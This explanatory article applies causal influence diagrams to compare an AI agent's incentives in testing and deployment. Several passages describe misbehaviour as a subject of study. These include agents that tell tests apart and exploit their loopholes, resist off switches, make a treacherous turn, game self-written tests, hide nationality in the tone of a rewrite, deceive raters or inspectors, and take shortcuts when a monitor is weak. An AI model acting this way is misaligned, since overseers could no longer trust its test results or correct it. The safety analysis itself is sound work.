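# Comparing an AI agent's incentives in evaluation and deployment with causal influence diagrams

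## Causal influence diagrams and the incentives read from them

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes represent what an agent can observe, what it decides, what its score depends on, and other relevant parts of its environment. Its arrows show what affects what. Researchers can often work out from the graph's shape alone, without any numbers, which parts of the world an agent with that score has reason to influence and which it has reason to respond to. The diagrams come from decision analysis and the theory of causation, and AI safety researchers use them to reason about machine-learning systems whose inner workings they cannot read. One natural use is to compare the situation an agent faces in testing with the one it faces in deployment.

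*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that pursues goals with little or no human oversight, using tools and acting on its environment, for instance by creating files or handing tasks to other agents. Its glossary defines evaluation as any systematic assessment of such a system's performance, capabilities, weak points or likely impact. Deployment means putting the system into operational use with real users. Because evaluation can continue after release, the two differ in regime (whether a given episode is a test or real work) rather than in timing.

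Testing an agent is useful mostly for predicting how it will behave elsewhere. If an agent deletes files it should have left alone on a dummy server, nothing of value is lost, and the result matters only as a sign of what would happen on a customer's machine. That inference assumes the agent behaves similarly in evaluation and deployment, and it may not. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from deployment and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Much simpler differences can matter too. For example, researchers have bypassed safety training just by putting a harmful request into the past tense. Comparing incentives addresses one possible reason for a gap in behaviour, which is that the agent has different things to gain in evaluation and deployment.

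### From decision aid to prediction

Decision analysts first used influence diagrams in 1973, according to *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective*, to model political conflicts in the Persian Gulf and to value information that the Defense Intelligence Agency was collecting. Analysts usually used decision trees, which give every possible sequence of events its own branch, but the region had too many possible sequences. Influence diagrams were first used to produce smaller trees with fewer probabilities to assess, and they also turned out to help analysts, experts and policy makers communicate. They caught on less in automated reasoning. In *Influence Diagrams*, Judea Pearl attributed this to a lack of the formal foundations that Bayesian networks (graphs of chance variables, without decisions) had from the start.

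All of this was meant to help someone make a decision. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses the diagrams to predict an agent's decisions instead. If the decision-maker is a machine-learning system and its designers know what score it maximises, the diagram that would help the system choose well also helps an outsider predict what it will choose, provided the system is good at choosing. Earlier researchers looked for useless observations mainly so that they could delete them and solve the problem faster. Everitt and colleagues wanted to use the deletions to learn about the agent.

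Their definition of an incentive to influence something was too broad. It covered anything the agent would gain from controlling, even if it had no way to do so, so a chess program always had an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, raised this objection and proposed narrower definitions, restricted to what the agent's decision can affect. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, then combined the two lines of work, and their definitions are given below. More recently, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) used the same diagrams to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

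### The diagram and the model behind it

One of the two examples that run through *Agent Incentives* is a content recommender, a system that picks posts to show a user and scores by the user's clicks. Its designers want posts that fit the user's interests. They do not want the system to work on the user's opinions until the clicks become easier to get. The arrows are:

- original opinion → opinion model → posts
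- original opinion → influenced opinion
- posts → influenced opinion → clicks
- posts → clicks

Posts are the decision and clicks the utility. The system never sees the user's original opinion, only a model of it.

A causal influence diagram is a directed graph without cycles whose nodes are chance variables (the 2021 paper calls them structure nodes), decisions and utilities. No arrow leaves a utility. An arrow into a chance variable or a utility represents causal influence. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the agent knows the variable's value when it decides.

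The graph doesn't specify how strong each effect is or whether it is positive or negative. A structural causal influence model adds this information. It is a tuple $\langle \mathcal{G}, \mathcal{E}, \mathbf{F}, P \rangle$, where $\mathcal{G}$ is the diagram, over variables with finitely many values, and $\mathcal{E}$ is a set of noise terms, one for each variable, which represent everything the modeller left out. The functions $\mathbf{F}$ compute each non-decision variable from its parents and its own noise term. $P$ is a probability distribution under which the noise terms are independent. All the randomness comes from the noise terms. The decision has no function yet, but once it and the noise terms are fixed, the functions determine every other variable.

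The agent supplies that missing function, called a policy and written $\pi$. It takes what the agent observes, plus a noise term in case the agent randomises, and returns a decision. With a policy in place, the model becomes an ordinary causal model in which one can compute probabilities and averages. A policy is optimal if it maximises $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathcal{U}]$, the expected sum of the utilities.

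An intervention, written $do(X=x)$, replaces the function for $X$ with the constant $x$ and leaves every other function unchanged. $W_x$ denotes the value that another variable $W$ then takes. Intervening on a variable differs from observing it. Because influence runs only along the arrows, overwriting the recommender's opinion model does not change the user's original opinion, even though observing the model gives information about that opinion.

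The agent (or the training process that shapes it) can adapt its decision rule to a pre-policy change. A post-policy change comes after the rule is settled, though the rule may still produce a different decision.

One more piece of machinery is necessary, a way to tell from the graph whether one variable can carry information about another. This is d-separation. Take two variables $X$ and $Y$, a set $\mathbf{Z}$ of variables whose values one already knows, and any path between $X$ and $Y$, ignoring the direction of the arrows. With $X$ and $Y$ themselves outside $\mathbf{Z}$, the set blocks the path in either of two cases:

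- the path contains a chain $A \to W \to B$ or a fork $A \leftarrow W \to B$, and $W$ is in $\mathbf{Z}$;
- the path contains a collider $A \to W \leftarrow B$, and neither $W$ nor any descendant of $W$ is in $\mathbf{Z}$.

If $\mathbf{Z}$ blocks every path between $X$ and $Y$, it d-separates them. The collider rule, under which knowing the middle variable opens the path, often confuses people. For example, a burglar and a small earthquake can each set off an alarm. Ordinarily, learning of the earthquake doesn't change how likely a burglar is. But if you already know that the alarm has rung, learning of the earthquake makes a burglar less likely, because the earthquake explains the alarm.

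The graph gives a stronger guarantee of independence than of dependence. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that if $\mathbf{Z}$ d-separates $X$ from $Y$, then the two are independent given $\mathbf{Z}$ in every distribution that fits the graph, and that otherwise they are dependent given $\mathbf{Z}$ in at least one such distribution. The incentive theorems have the same form.

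### Value of information

A variable has value of information when the agent could do strictly better, on average, by seeing it before deciding than without seeing it. This applies only to variables that are not downstream of the decision, because an arrow from a downstream variable back to the decision would create a cycle.

The graphical test goes through the notion of a requisite observation. Let $\mathbf{U}^D$ be the utilities downstream of the decision $D$. For an observation $X$, let $\mathbf{R}$ collect the decision and all the agent's other observations. Then $X$ is nonrequisite when

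$$X \perp \mathbf{U}^D \mid \mathbf{R},$$

that is, when $\mathbf{R}$ d-separates $X$ from every utility the agent can still affect. Otherwise $X$ is requisite. For a variable that the agent does not observe, one first draws the missing arrow from $X$ to $D$ and then applies the test. Everitt and colleagues proved that a single-decision diagram admits value of information for $X$ exactly when $X$ passes as requisite in this amended graph.

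In the recommender, the opinion model is requisite because a path from it to clicks stays open even when we know which posts were shown. That path runs back to the original opinion, then forward through the influenced opinion to clicks.

The 2019 paper gives an example of the opposite case, in which a system recommends a calorie intake for a user's fitness. The system sees the step count from a fitness tracker and an estimate of walking distance computed from the step count alone. The estimate contains information about how active the user is, but the step count already provides all of it, so the estimate is nonrequisite and an optimal recommendation can ignore it. Removing the information arrows from all nonrequisite observations gives the minimal reduction of the diagram. This removes one arrow in the calorie example and none in the recommender.

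### Response incentives

A variable has value of information if an agent would gain from observing it. There is a response incentive on a variable if the agent's decision would react to changes in it, which can be true even if the agent never observes the variable.

A policy responds to $X$ if there is some intervention $do(X=x)$ and some setting $\varepsilon$ of the noise terms for which $D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon)$, meaning that changing $X$ would change the decision in some circumstances. $X$ has a response incentive if all optimal policies respond to it, so one optimal policy that ignores $X$ rules the incentive out. Everitt, Fox and colleagues stress in a plain-language account for the Causal Incentives Working Group that the intervention is post-policy, so the agent cannot revise its policy in response.

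The theorem is that a single-decision diagram admits a response incentive on $X$ if and only if its minimal reduction contains a directed path from $X$ to $D$. The "only if" half of the proof is easy to follow. There is always an optimal policy that uses only requisite observations. If every path from $X$ to the decision passes through a nonrequisite observation, that policy cannot respond to $X$, so not all optimal policies do.

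The other example that runs through *Agent Incentives* shows that a variable can have a response incentive without value of information, and the reverse. A university uses a model to predict applicants' grades from their gender and high school. By assumption, race influences which high school an applicant attended, the school influences education and thereby grades, and gender has no effect on grades. Gender is therefore a nonrequisite observation, so the minimal reduction removes its arrow and there is no response incentive on it. Race lacks value of information, because the predictor doesn't observe it and would gain nothing from doing so once it knows the school. But race does have a response incentive, because the path from race through high school to the prediction remains in the minimal reduction. If the high school is hidden from the predictor, race loses its response incentive and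 gains value of information, because the predictor no longer has another source for the information race provides about grades.

Whether a response incentive is welcome depends on the variable. Most people would want a system to have one on its shutdown button.

### Instrumental control incentives

A variable has value of control if the agent could achieve higher expected utility by choosing that variable's function. A diagram admits value of control for a variable exactly when the diagram's minimal reduction has a directed path from that variable to a utility. The user's original opinion meets this condition even though no recommendation can change it, so value of control is a poor guide to what a recommender will do.

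An instrumental control incentive adds the requirement of feasibility: the agent's own decision must affect its utility by way of the variable. The formal definition compares the utility the agent gets with a hypothetical one, written $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$. Let $\mathbf{c}$ be what the agent observes in a given situation. An instrumental control incentive on $X$ is present there when every optimal policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

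$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U} - \mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{c}] \neq 0.$$

The 2021 paper leaves the choice of $d$ implicit. Carey and colleagues had specified in 2020 that this average difference need only be nonzero for some alternative decision $d$.

The expression $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ is a nested counterfactual, one hypothetical inside another. The inner hypothetical gives the value $X$ would have taken had the agent decided $d$. The outer one gives the utility that results when $X$ is forced to that value but the agent still makes the decision its policy selects. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision, one acting on the world only through $X$ and the other acting in every other way. If the first copy makes a difference to utility, there is an instrumental control incentive on $X$.

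A version of the recommender with only three variables, and with numbers invented here, illustrates the instrumental control incentive. Posts are political ($D=1$) or apolitical ($D=0$). Political posts agitate the user, so influenced opinion copies the decision, $O = D$. Clicks are $U = D + 2O$. Political posts get $1 + 2 = 3$ clicks and apolitical posts get none, so the only optimal policy always shows political posts. Under the alternative decision $d = 0$, the user would have stayed calm, so $O_d = 0$. If the posts stay political but the user has that calm opinion, clicks are $1 + 0 = 1$. Since 1 differs from 3, there is an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion. Switching entirely to apolitical posts would lose three clicks, and the nested counterfactual isolates the two that come through the user's opinion.

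A single-decision diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if a directed path from the decision to a utility node passes through $X$. In the full recommender, the influenced opinion and the clicks lie on such paths, but the original opinion and the opinion model do not. Everitt and colleagues suggest that the recommender might act on this incentive by showing posts that stir strong feelings, since a more emotional user may be easier to predict, which could lead to more clicks later.

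They also propose scoring the system by the clicks that a separately trained model of the user's preferences predicts, so that the path through the influenced opinion no longer reaches the utility. The system still has an incentive to pick posts the user would like. This repair works only if the model predicts the clicks of the user with their original opinion. If the model's predictions reflected the effect of earlier posts on that opinion, the incentive to influence it would return.

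Without this incentive, the redesigned recommender may still change people's opinions, even in a consistent direction, as a side effect of showing them what they like, but it gains nothing by doing so. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes an instrumental control incentive, which concerns whether optimal policies gain or lose from control over the variable, from intention, which concerns the agent's reasons for choosing its policy. The graphical criteria for the two are nevertheless the same.

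More recently, *MONA* (2025) used the test to compare two training methods. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent on the rewards of a whole sequence of steps, so each action has directed paths to utility through all the later states and rewards, and the diagram admits a control incentive on every one of them. The paper's own method splits up the sequence so that an action has such paths only through the state it directly produces and the rewards attached to that state, which removes the control incentive on everything later.

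### What the theorems guarantee

Everitt and colleagues describe all their graphical tests as sound and complete. Soundness means that if a graph fails the test, no structural causal influence model that fits the graph has the incentive, whatever the model's functions and probabilities. Completeness means that if the graph passes, at least one model that fits it has the incentive. So no test that uses only the graph can do better.

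Completeness is harder to prove than soundness, and it does not follow from the completeness of d-separation. An open path between an observation and a utility means that the two may be statistically dependent, but the observation might still never change the best decision or raise expected utility. The proof therefore has to construct, for any graph that passes the criterion, a model in which the observation raises expected utility. Earlier papers had proved soundness for value of information, and *Agent Incentives* gives what it describes as the first correct proof of completeness.

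This is why the theorems are about whether a graph *admits* an incentive, rather than whether a particular model *has* it. If we change the invented click formula above to $U = D + 0 \cdot O$, the diagram still has the arrow from opinion to clicks and still admits an instrumental control incentive on opinion. But clicks are now 1 whether the user is agitated or calm, so this particular model does not have the incentive. A positive graphical result shows that an incentive is possible, but confirming it requires numbers, and the result does not measure how strong the incentive would be. A negative result rules out the incentive if the graph is correct.

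All of these theorems apply to diagrams with a single decision. Such diagrams can represent supervised learning, one-off choices made with some information, and even a task with many steps, if one treats the choice of the entire policy as one decision. But as Everitt and colleagues note in their account for the working group, one can then no longer say which step an incentive belongs to. The alternative is to hold every decision but one fixed, which is a poor model when the other decisions would adapt.

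Part of the theory has been extended beyond a single decision. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) extended the value-of-information test to diagrams with several decisions that can be optimised one at a time, but it left out the value of remembering one's own past decisions. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) described existing work on response and control incentives as limited to one agent making one decision, and proposed causal games, which allow several agents, as a basis for generalising it. An evaluator who designs tests with the agent's reaction in mind is a second decision-maker, so the 2021 theorems as they stand do not cover the evaluator and agent together.

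## First view: draw each environment as its own diagram and compare

The simplest way to compare an agent's incentives in evaluation and deployment is to draw a causal influence diagram of each, apply the same graphical tests to both and see where the results differ. This doesn't require running the agent, because the arrows represent how people set up the two environments, such as what the agent can read, what the scoring program takes as input and who acts on the score.

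### What designers know before they run the agent

Finding out what causes what is usually the hard part of causal modelling. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues accept that this applies to their method too, but point out that many of the relationships follow directly from the designers' choices about the agent and its objective. For example, if a team's scoring script never reads the server logs, the diagram has no arrow from the logs to the score, and the team can confirm this by reading the script. A missing path in a correct graph rules the incentive out altogether, which a test run can't do because it shows only what an agent did on the tasks somebody tried.

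Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023), in *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, distinguish auditing a fixed model from evaluating a training procedure. A fairness audit computes a chosen measure of fairness for that model. Evaluating a training procedure means asking whether every optimal policy would violate the measure, and a diagram is often enough to answer this before any model is trained.

An agent's incentives depend on its learning algorithm as well as its environment. *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, describes agents that people can interrupt or override. Black-box optimisation methods, such as evolutionary strategies, take every causal relationship in the environment into account, and the resulting agents try both to disable their off switch and to obscure their policy. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, does neither, because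 its update rule works as if nobody will override the agent's next action. Experiments in small simulated worlds confirmed this. In one of them, an agent had to behave well in simulation before it could be deployed in reality, and the black-box optimisers showed something like a "treacherous turn", in which an agent behaves well only until it is free to stop. So an evaluator who represents both environments correctly can still draw the wrong arrows if they are mistaken about the training method.

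*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), which proposes incentive mechanisms to build into personal AI assistants, calls the whole approach descriptive, meaning that it shows what an agent has an incentive to do, given a causal graph. Someone still has to supply the graph and separately measure whether the agent's behaviour follows the incentive.

### Answers that change what they predict

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) is the precedent for comparing diagrams in this way. It uses the same notation to diagram about a dozen ways of training and using advanced AI systems. It compares designs with one another, not testing with deployment, but the method is the same. In one proposal, for instance, the agent's reward depends directly on the user's preferences, while in another the preferences affect the reward only through the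 user's feedback. The diagrams make this difference obvious even though the two proposals sound alike in prose.

Their clearest pair concerns question-answering systems. In ordinary supervised learning, the system receives a question, such as an image, and gives an answer, such as the name of the main object in it. Its reward depends on whether the answer matches the true state of the world, which the training data record as a label. The labels are produced independently of the system, so the diagram has arrows from the answer and the state to the reward, but none from the answer to the state.

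The second diagram adds that missing arrow. Suppose a system predicts stock prices online, and its labels are the prices after people have traded on its predictions. It predicts that a company's shares will be worthless in a week. If enough people trust the prediction, the company may quickly go bankrupt, making the prediction accurate and earning the system full reward. The added arrow completes a directed path answer → state → reward, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on the state of the world, which the first diagram does not. Everitt and colleagues, who give the same example in their other 2019 paper, add that an answer can also make itself wrong, when traders act on a forecast that would have been right if nobody had heard it.

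The two diagrams could easily describe the same product. A developer who tests a price predictor on last year's prices is working with the first, since no answer can change prices already on record. Once traders read its forecasts live, the second applies. An excellent record on old prices is therefore no evidence about self-fulfilling prophecies. (Everitt and colleagues expect a system trained on independent labels to go on acting as if its answers had no effect, but that is a claim about trained policies, which the graphs alone cannot settle.)

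### The counterfactual oracle

A designer can remove this incentive and still ask about the future. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposed a counterfactual oracle. An oracle is an AI system that can act only by answering questions. After each answer there is a small chance of an "erasure", written $E$. If an erasure happens, people never see the answer, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it. Otherwise, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before people read the answer.

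Let $F$ be the quantity in question, $o$ the oracle's answer and $I_E$ a variable that equals 1 if the erasure happens and 0 otherwise. With squared error as the penalty, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-I_E\,(F-o)^2\right] = -P(E)\;\mathbb{E}\left[(F-o)^2 \mid E\right],$$

which is highest at $o = \mathbb{E}[F \mid E]$. Nobody reads the answer when $E$ happens, so in the only cases that earn anything, $o$ cannot affect $F$. The oracle can improve its reward by forecasting better, but not by changing what happens.

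Everitt and colleagues drew this as two diagrams, one for each outcome of the coin flip. When people read the answer, the reward is always zero, so the first diagram has no arrows into the reward. When the oracle earns a reward, nobody reads the answer, so the second diagram has no arrow from the answer to the state. Neither diagram contains a complete path from the answer through the state to the reward. In the frameworks paper, Everitt and colleagues represented the same fix as a single "twin network", which places the actual world beside a counterfactual copy in which nobody reads the answer. Only the copy can affect the reward.

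The oracle is a rare case in which designers deliberately made test and use different. The design works only if the oracle cannot distinguish the two. Every answer that people will read earns zero, so an oracle that could detect that people would read its answer would have no incentive to give a useful one. Armstrong and O'Rourke mention a less obvious failure. If users respond to an erasure by putting the same question to a second oracle, the first oracle may predict this, and its forecast then describes a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer.

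An oracle that learns only from erased episodes also makes less accurate published predictions, which they illustrated by training a small neural network this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the prediction, company number $i$ earns $26 - i$. If people see it, investors and customers react, and the company earns 70% of that amount plus 60% of whatever the oracle predicted. If a company would have earned 6 and the oracle predicts 6, the company earns $4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8$. The network's error fell to zero in erased episodes but not on published predictions, because it was forecasting what profits would be if nobody saw its forecasts. An oracle scored on published predictions would do better to answer 10.5, which is perfectly accurate only because publishing it raises the profit to $0.7 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 10.5 = 10.5$.

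The idea is still in use. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests asking a purely predictive AI system how likely an event is on the assumption that the system's output has no influence on reality. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that anyone who has read the answer knows this assumption is false, so the answer describes a world other than the real one. Asking for an answer that remains true after people read it creates another problem, because there may be several such answers. For example, a startup's chance of success might be 10% if the system announces 10% and 90% if it announces 90%, so the system would influence the outcome by choosing between them. Heitzig proposes that the system instead report a set of probabilities determined by a fixed rule, so that it has no such choice to make.

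*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) breaks the path at its other end, by removing the arrow from world to reward. The arrow from answer to world stays, since people may act on the predictor's answers. The predictor may also forecast the effects of its answers, but those effects never feed back into training as a reward.

### The procedure

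To apply the same method to evaluation and deployment, one can proceed as follows.

1. Fix one list of variables for both environments. It should include everything whose control by the agent would matter to the evaluator.
2. Draw the arrows of each environment from what is known about its design. A variable that does not exist in one of them simply drops out of that diagram.
3. Assume a goal, and attach the same utility to both diagrams.
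4. Find the incentives that each diagram admits. For control incentives, this means finding every variable on a directed path from the decision to the utility.
5. Take the set differences in both directions.

Let $C_{\text{ev}}$ and $C_{\text{dep}}$ be the sets of variables for which the evaluation and deployment diagrams, respectively, admit a control incentive. The agent may have reason to control the variables in $C_{\text{ev}} \setminus C_{\text{dep}}$ only during evaluation, and those in $C_{\text{dep}} \setminus C_{\text{ev}}$ only during deployment. If both differences are empty, the incentives could still differ in strength, since even identical graphs can have different probabilities and utilities.

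Software can do the fourth step. PyCID, a Python library by Fox, Everitt and colleagues (2021), takes a list of arrows and the names of the decision and the utility. The function `admits_ici_list` then returns the variables with an admitted instrumental control incentive, and `admits_ri_list` does the same for response incentives. Fox and colleagues ran the library on the content recommender and its redesign, and it gave the expected result for the user's opinion. PyCID also lists the decision and the utility, which are trivially on the path.

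Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, had already used two diagrams for one agent, one for a "learning world" in which it acts and one for a "planning world" in which it works out what to do. Holtman argues that the pair shows some details that a single diagram hides, and labels each variable with the diagram it belongs to. In one of the designs, pressing the stop button has no effect in the planning world, so the agent has no direct incentive to keep people away from it. But the agent can still have an indirect incentive to do so. An agent with the goal of making paperclips might find, while planning, that threatening people works better if it first blocks their access to the button. So in the fourth step, it is not enough to check only the path the designer had in mind.

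### A coding agent in evaluation and deployment

An example invented here shows the procedure at work. A company tests a coding agent, releases it if the results are good enough, and afterwards keeps it in service or withdraws it. The list has five variables:

- $T$, the task;
- $D$, the code the agent submits, which is its decision;
- $Q$, the real quality of that code;
- $S$, the test score;
- $L$, the operator's decision to release the agent or keep it in service.

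Both environments have the arrows $T \to D$, $T \to Q$ and $D \to Q$, because the agent reads the task, and the quality of the code depends on the task and what the agent wrote. Evaluation adds $T \to S$, $D \to S$ and $S \to L$, because a test suite suited to the task runs the code, and the operator relies on the score. Deployment has no score and adds only $Q \to L$, because the operator sees how well the software works in practice.

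These facts don't determine the agent's goal, so the table covers three possible goals. Each goal adds a utility node with one arrow into it, from $Q$, $S$ or $L$. The table leaves out $D$ and the utility node.

| Assumed goal | Control incentives in evaluation | Control incentives in deployment | Only in evaluation | Only in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | $\{Q\}$ | $\{Q\}$ | none | none |
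| Score | $\{S\}$ | none | $\{S\}$ | none |
| Staying in service | $\{S, L\}$ | $\{Q, L\}$ | $\{S\}$ | $\{Q\}$ |

An agent that cares about quality has the same control incentives in both environments. One that cares about the score has nothing to pursue in deployment, so all its policies are equally good there and the diagram gives no prediction. The agent in the last row wants to stay in service. In deployment it has a reason to write good code, because the operator responds to quality, but in evaluation it needs only the score. Its test results would be a poor guide to its work in deployment, which might be better than the tests suggest.

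Comparing response incentives shows no further difference between the diagrams. The agent observes only the task, and both diagrams admit a response incentive on the task whenever the goal exists in both environments.

The answer therefore depends heavily on the assumed goal. An evaluator who filled in only the first row would conclude that the two environments match. Evaluators can't tell from the design of the environments what goal the agent has, so it makes sense to run the comparison for several goals, including ones that training might have produced by accident.

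The table also suggests how to build a better test. In evaluation, the arrow $D \to S$ lets the code affect the score without going through quality. Suppose the company could replace that arrow with $Q \to S$, so that code affects the score only through its quality. An agent whose goal is to get a high score, or to stay in service, would then have a control incentive on quality in evaluation too. On this view, a test is well built when every directed path from code to score passes through quality. How closely the score then follows quality depends on numbers that the graph doesn't include.

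The sets in the table are not enough to check this, so the evaluator has to look at the individual paths. If the company added $Q \to S$ but left $D \to S$ in place, the entry for staying in service would be $\{Q, S, L\}$, as in the well-built test, even though the agent could still raise its score without improving the code.

Agents do use paths of this kind. In an experiment in *MONA*, a language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code, which was scored on whether it passed them. Another model rewarded the tests for being correct, but not for covering the whole problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the coding model learned to write correct but trivial tests, so its measured score rose while its code did badly on held-out tests. When the researchers trained each step only on its own reward, which closes the path through the model's own tests, the measured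 score was lower but the code was better. The researchers acknowledge that a second path stays open, corresponding to the arrow $D \to S$ in the invented example, because the code can check for the expected test cases and return the right output for each.

The same experiments show how a small design choice can restore a path. In a second task, the model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided whether to accept it. In one version, a frozen model made the loan decision from the rewrite, and the outcome determined the rewrite's score. The model in training learned to convey nationality through the tone of its rewrite, and the frozen model detected it.

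Adding a checker doesn't necessarily help either. Ward, Everitt and colleagues compare diagrams of an AI system that learns from a human's ratings, with and without a second AI system that advises the human. The adviser may make the human harder to deceive. But the path from the learning system's behaviour through the human to the rating remains, so the system still has an incentive to deceive the human, and it now has an incentive to deceive the adviser too.

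### Who chooses the variables

One objection is that the modeller can change the result by drawing the diagrams differently. In the coding example, the modeller could merge quality and score into one variable, $R$, for how well the code did. Both environments would then have the same arrows, $T \to D$, $T \to R$, $D \to R$ and $R \to L$. An agent that wants to stay in service would have control incentives on $R$ and $L$ in both, so the diagrams would no longer show a difference in its incentives.

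In the frameworks paper, Everitt and colleagues reply that an accurate diagram must meet two demanding conditions. It should have a directed path from one variable to another exactly when changing the first from outside could affect the second. And if two variables remain statistically dependent once certain others are known, the graph must not d-separate them given those others. These conditions limit which variables one can leave out. When an agent learns from a person's feedback, for example, the diagram has to include the person's preferences, because they make separate pieces of feedback correlated even though no piece causes another.

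The conditions don't fully determine the diagram. The modeller can still combine or split variables, and has to balance detail against the overall picture. For example, the usual diagram of reinforcement learning has a single node for the state of the environment. If the agent could alter the mechanism that computes its reward, the modeller can give that mechanism its own node, which makes an incentive to tamper with it visible. The coarser diagram is accurate but doesn't show this incentive.

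The merged coding diagram seems to be another example of this. It meets both conditions but is useless to an evaluator who wants to know whether the agent has reason to improve its code or only its score. A sensible rule is to keep two variables separate whenever it would matter which one the agent controls, and to use the same list of variables for both environments, so that a difference between the diagrams cannot come from drawing one in more detail. This requires the evaluator to suspect in advance that one variable could change without the other.

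The modeller also has to choose which variable is the decision. Ward and colleagues consider a system whose overseers read its internal activations as well as its behaviour, and ask which of the two is the decision. They imagine retraining the system with a human who rewards different things. Training would change the network's internals but not how behaviour follows from them, so of the two, the internals are the decision. The overseers' reading of the internals then lies on a path from decision to reward, and the diagram admits an incentive to fool them. If the modeller treated the behaviour as the decision, the reading would not be downstream of it and the diagram would not show this incentive. When a developer inspects an agent's internals during testing but not in deployment, this choice determines whether the comparison shows an evaluation-only incentive to mislead the inspectors.

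## Incentive differences that the graphs detect and those they miss

Comparing two correctly drawn diagrams gives the firmest conclusions about incentives that an environment lacks, because a missing path rules out an incentive whatever the model's parameters. For control incentives, suppose the deployment diagram has no directed path from the agent's decision $D$ through a variable $X$ to a utility. Then either the decision cannot affect $X$, or $X$ cannot affect the utility. In the first case, $X$ has the same value whatever the agent decides, so $X_d = X$. In the second, forcing $X$ to another value does not change the utility. Either way, $\mathcal{U}_{X_d} = \mathcal{U}$ for every setting of the noise terms. Everitt and colleagues use this equality to prove that there is no instrumental control incentive on $X$.

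A path shows only that an incentive is possible. If only the test diagram has one, the incentive is absent in deployment but may also be absent in the test, so the environments may not differ. If both diagrams have the path, the incentive could exist in both environments, in one or in neither. Even if it exists in both, the agent's best choice may differ between them.

Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, notes that nobody has established how often an incentive is present when a graph admits it. Carey suggests that a proof might resemble the known result that two variables are almost always statistically dependent when the graph does not d-separate them. If a similar result holds for incentives, a path in the graph would be good evidence that some incentive exists, but not of its size.

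*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) points out that when the causal structure is uncertain, the analysis is simple enough to repeat for several possible structures. For example, a team that isn't sure whether operators will read the agent's logs can draw a deployment diagram for each case and check whether the result changes.

Everitt and colleagues concede that changing causal relationships are also hard to express in the diagrams. If a monitor works only until somebody switches it off, the diagram still needs a permanent arrow from the agent's decision to the monitor's output. Carey notes that a probability tree sometimes fits better, since each sequence of events has its own branch.

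Comparing control incentives also misses side effects. Suppose an agent earns its score by freeing disk space, and the server holds customers' files only in deployment. Losing the files does not affect the score, so neither diagram admits a control incentive on them. To cover such cases, Carey defines an impact incentive, which is present on a variable when every optimal policy moves that variable more than a chosen distance from where a baseline policy would leave it. A single-decision diagram admits an impact incentive whenever the variable and a utility are both downstream of the decision, even if no path connects them. The files would therefore appear on the list of impact incentives for deployment but not on the list for the test.

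### A monitor with the same graph in both environments

In the next example, also invented here, the graphs are identical. An agent can do a task honestly for a reward of 0.2 or take a shortcut for a reward of 1. If a monitor flags the agent, its reward falls by 2. The monitor never flags honest work. It flags the shortcut with probability 0.9 in the test and 0.1 in deployment.

Let $D$ be the agent's decision, $F$ a variable that equals 1 if the monitor raises a flag and 0 otherwise, and $U$ the payoff. Both diagrams have the arrows $D \to F$, $F \to U$ and $D \to U$, so both admit a control incentive on the flag. If $p$ is the probability that the monitor flags the shortcut, the shortcut is worth $1 - 2p$ on average:

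$$\text{test: } 1 - 2(0.9) = -0.8, \qquad \text{deployment: } 1 - 2(0.1) = 0.8.$$

Honest work is worth 0.2 in both. The best choice is therefore honest work in the test and the shortcut in deployment.

By the definition, the incentive is present in both environments, not just possible. In the test, the optimal policy is honest work, worth 0.2. If the agent still worked honestly but the flag behaved as if it had taken the shortcut, the expected payoff would be $0.2 - 2(0.9) = -1.6$, not 0.2. In deployment, the optimal policy is the shortcut, worth 0.8. If the agent still took the shortcut but the flag behaved as if it had worked honestly, there would never be a flag and the payoff would be 1.0, not 0.8. The agent therefore has a reason to avoid the flag in both environments, but it works honestly only in the test, because the shortcut is flagged with probability 0.9 there and only 0.1 in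 deployment.

Honest work and the shortcut are equally good at $p = 0.4$, and the best choice changes only when $p$ crosses that value. A deployment monitor that caught half of all shortcuts would be much weaker than the test monitor, but honest work would still be best. If deployment had no monitor, the arrow $D \to F$ would disappear and the graphs would differ. Comparing the graphs would therefore reveal the removal of the monitor but not a cut in its detection rate from 0.9 to 0.1, although both changes make the shortcut the best choice.

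### Comparing the models behind the graphs

Comparing full structural causal influence models instead of graphs gives the right answer for the monitor. This involves filling in the functions and probabilities and calculating the optimal policies in each environment, so it requires the numbers that the graphical method was meant to do without. Carey makes a related point, that someone with abundant experimental data could compute the safety properties they care about directly and would not need the graphical tests.

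A less demanding fix is to keep one graph and mark the variables that the two environments produce differently. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025), which bounds an agent's behaviour in new environments, gives a suitable definition. Two causal models over the same variables differ by a shift on $X$ if they have different functions for $X$, different distributions for its noise term, or both.

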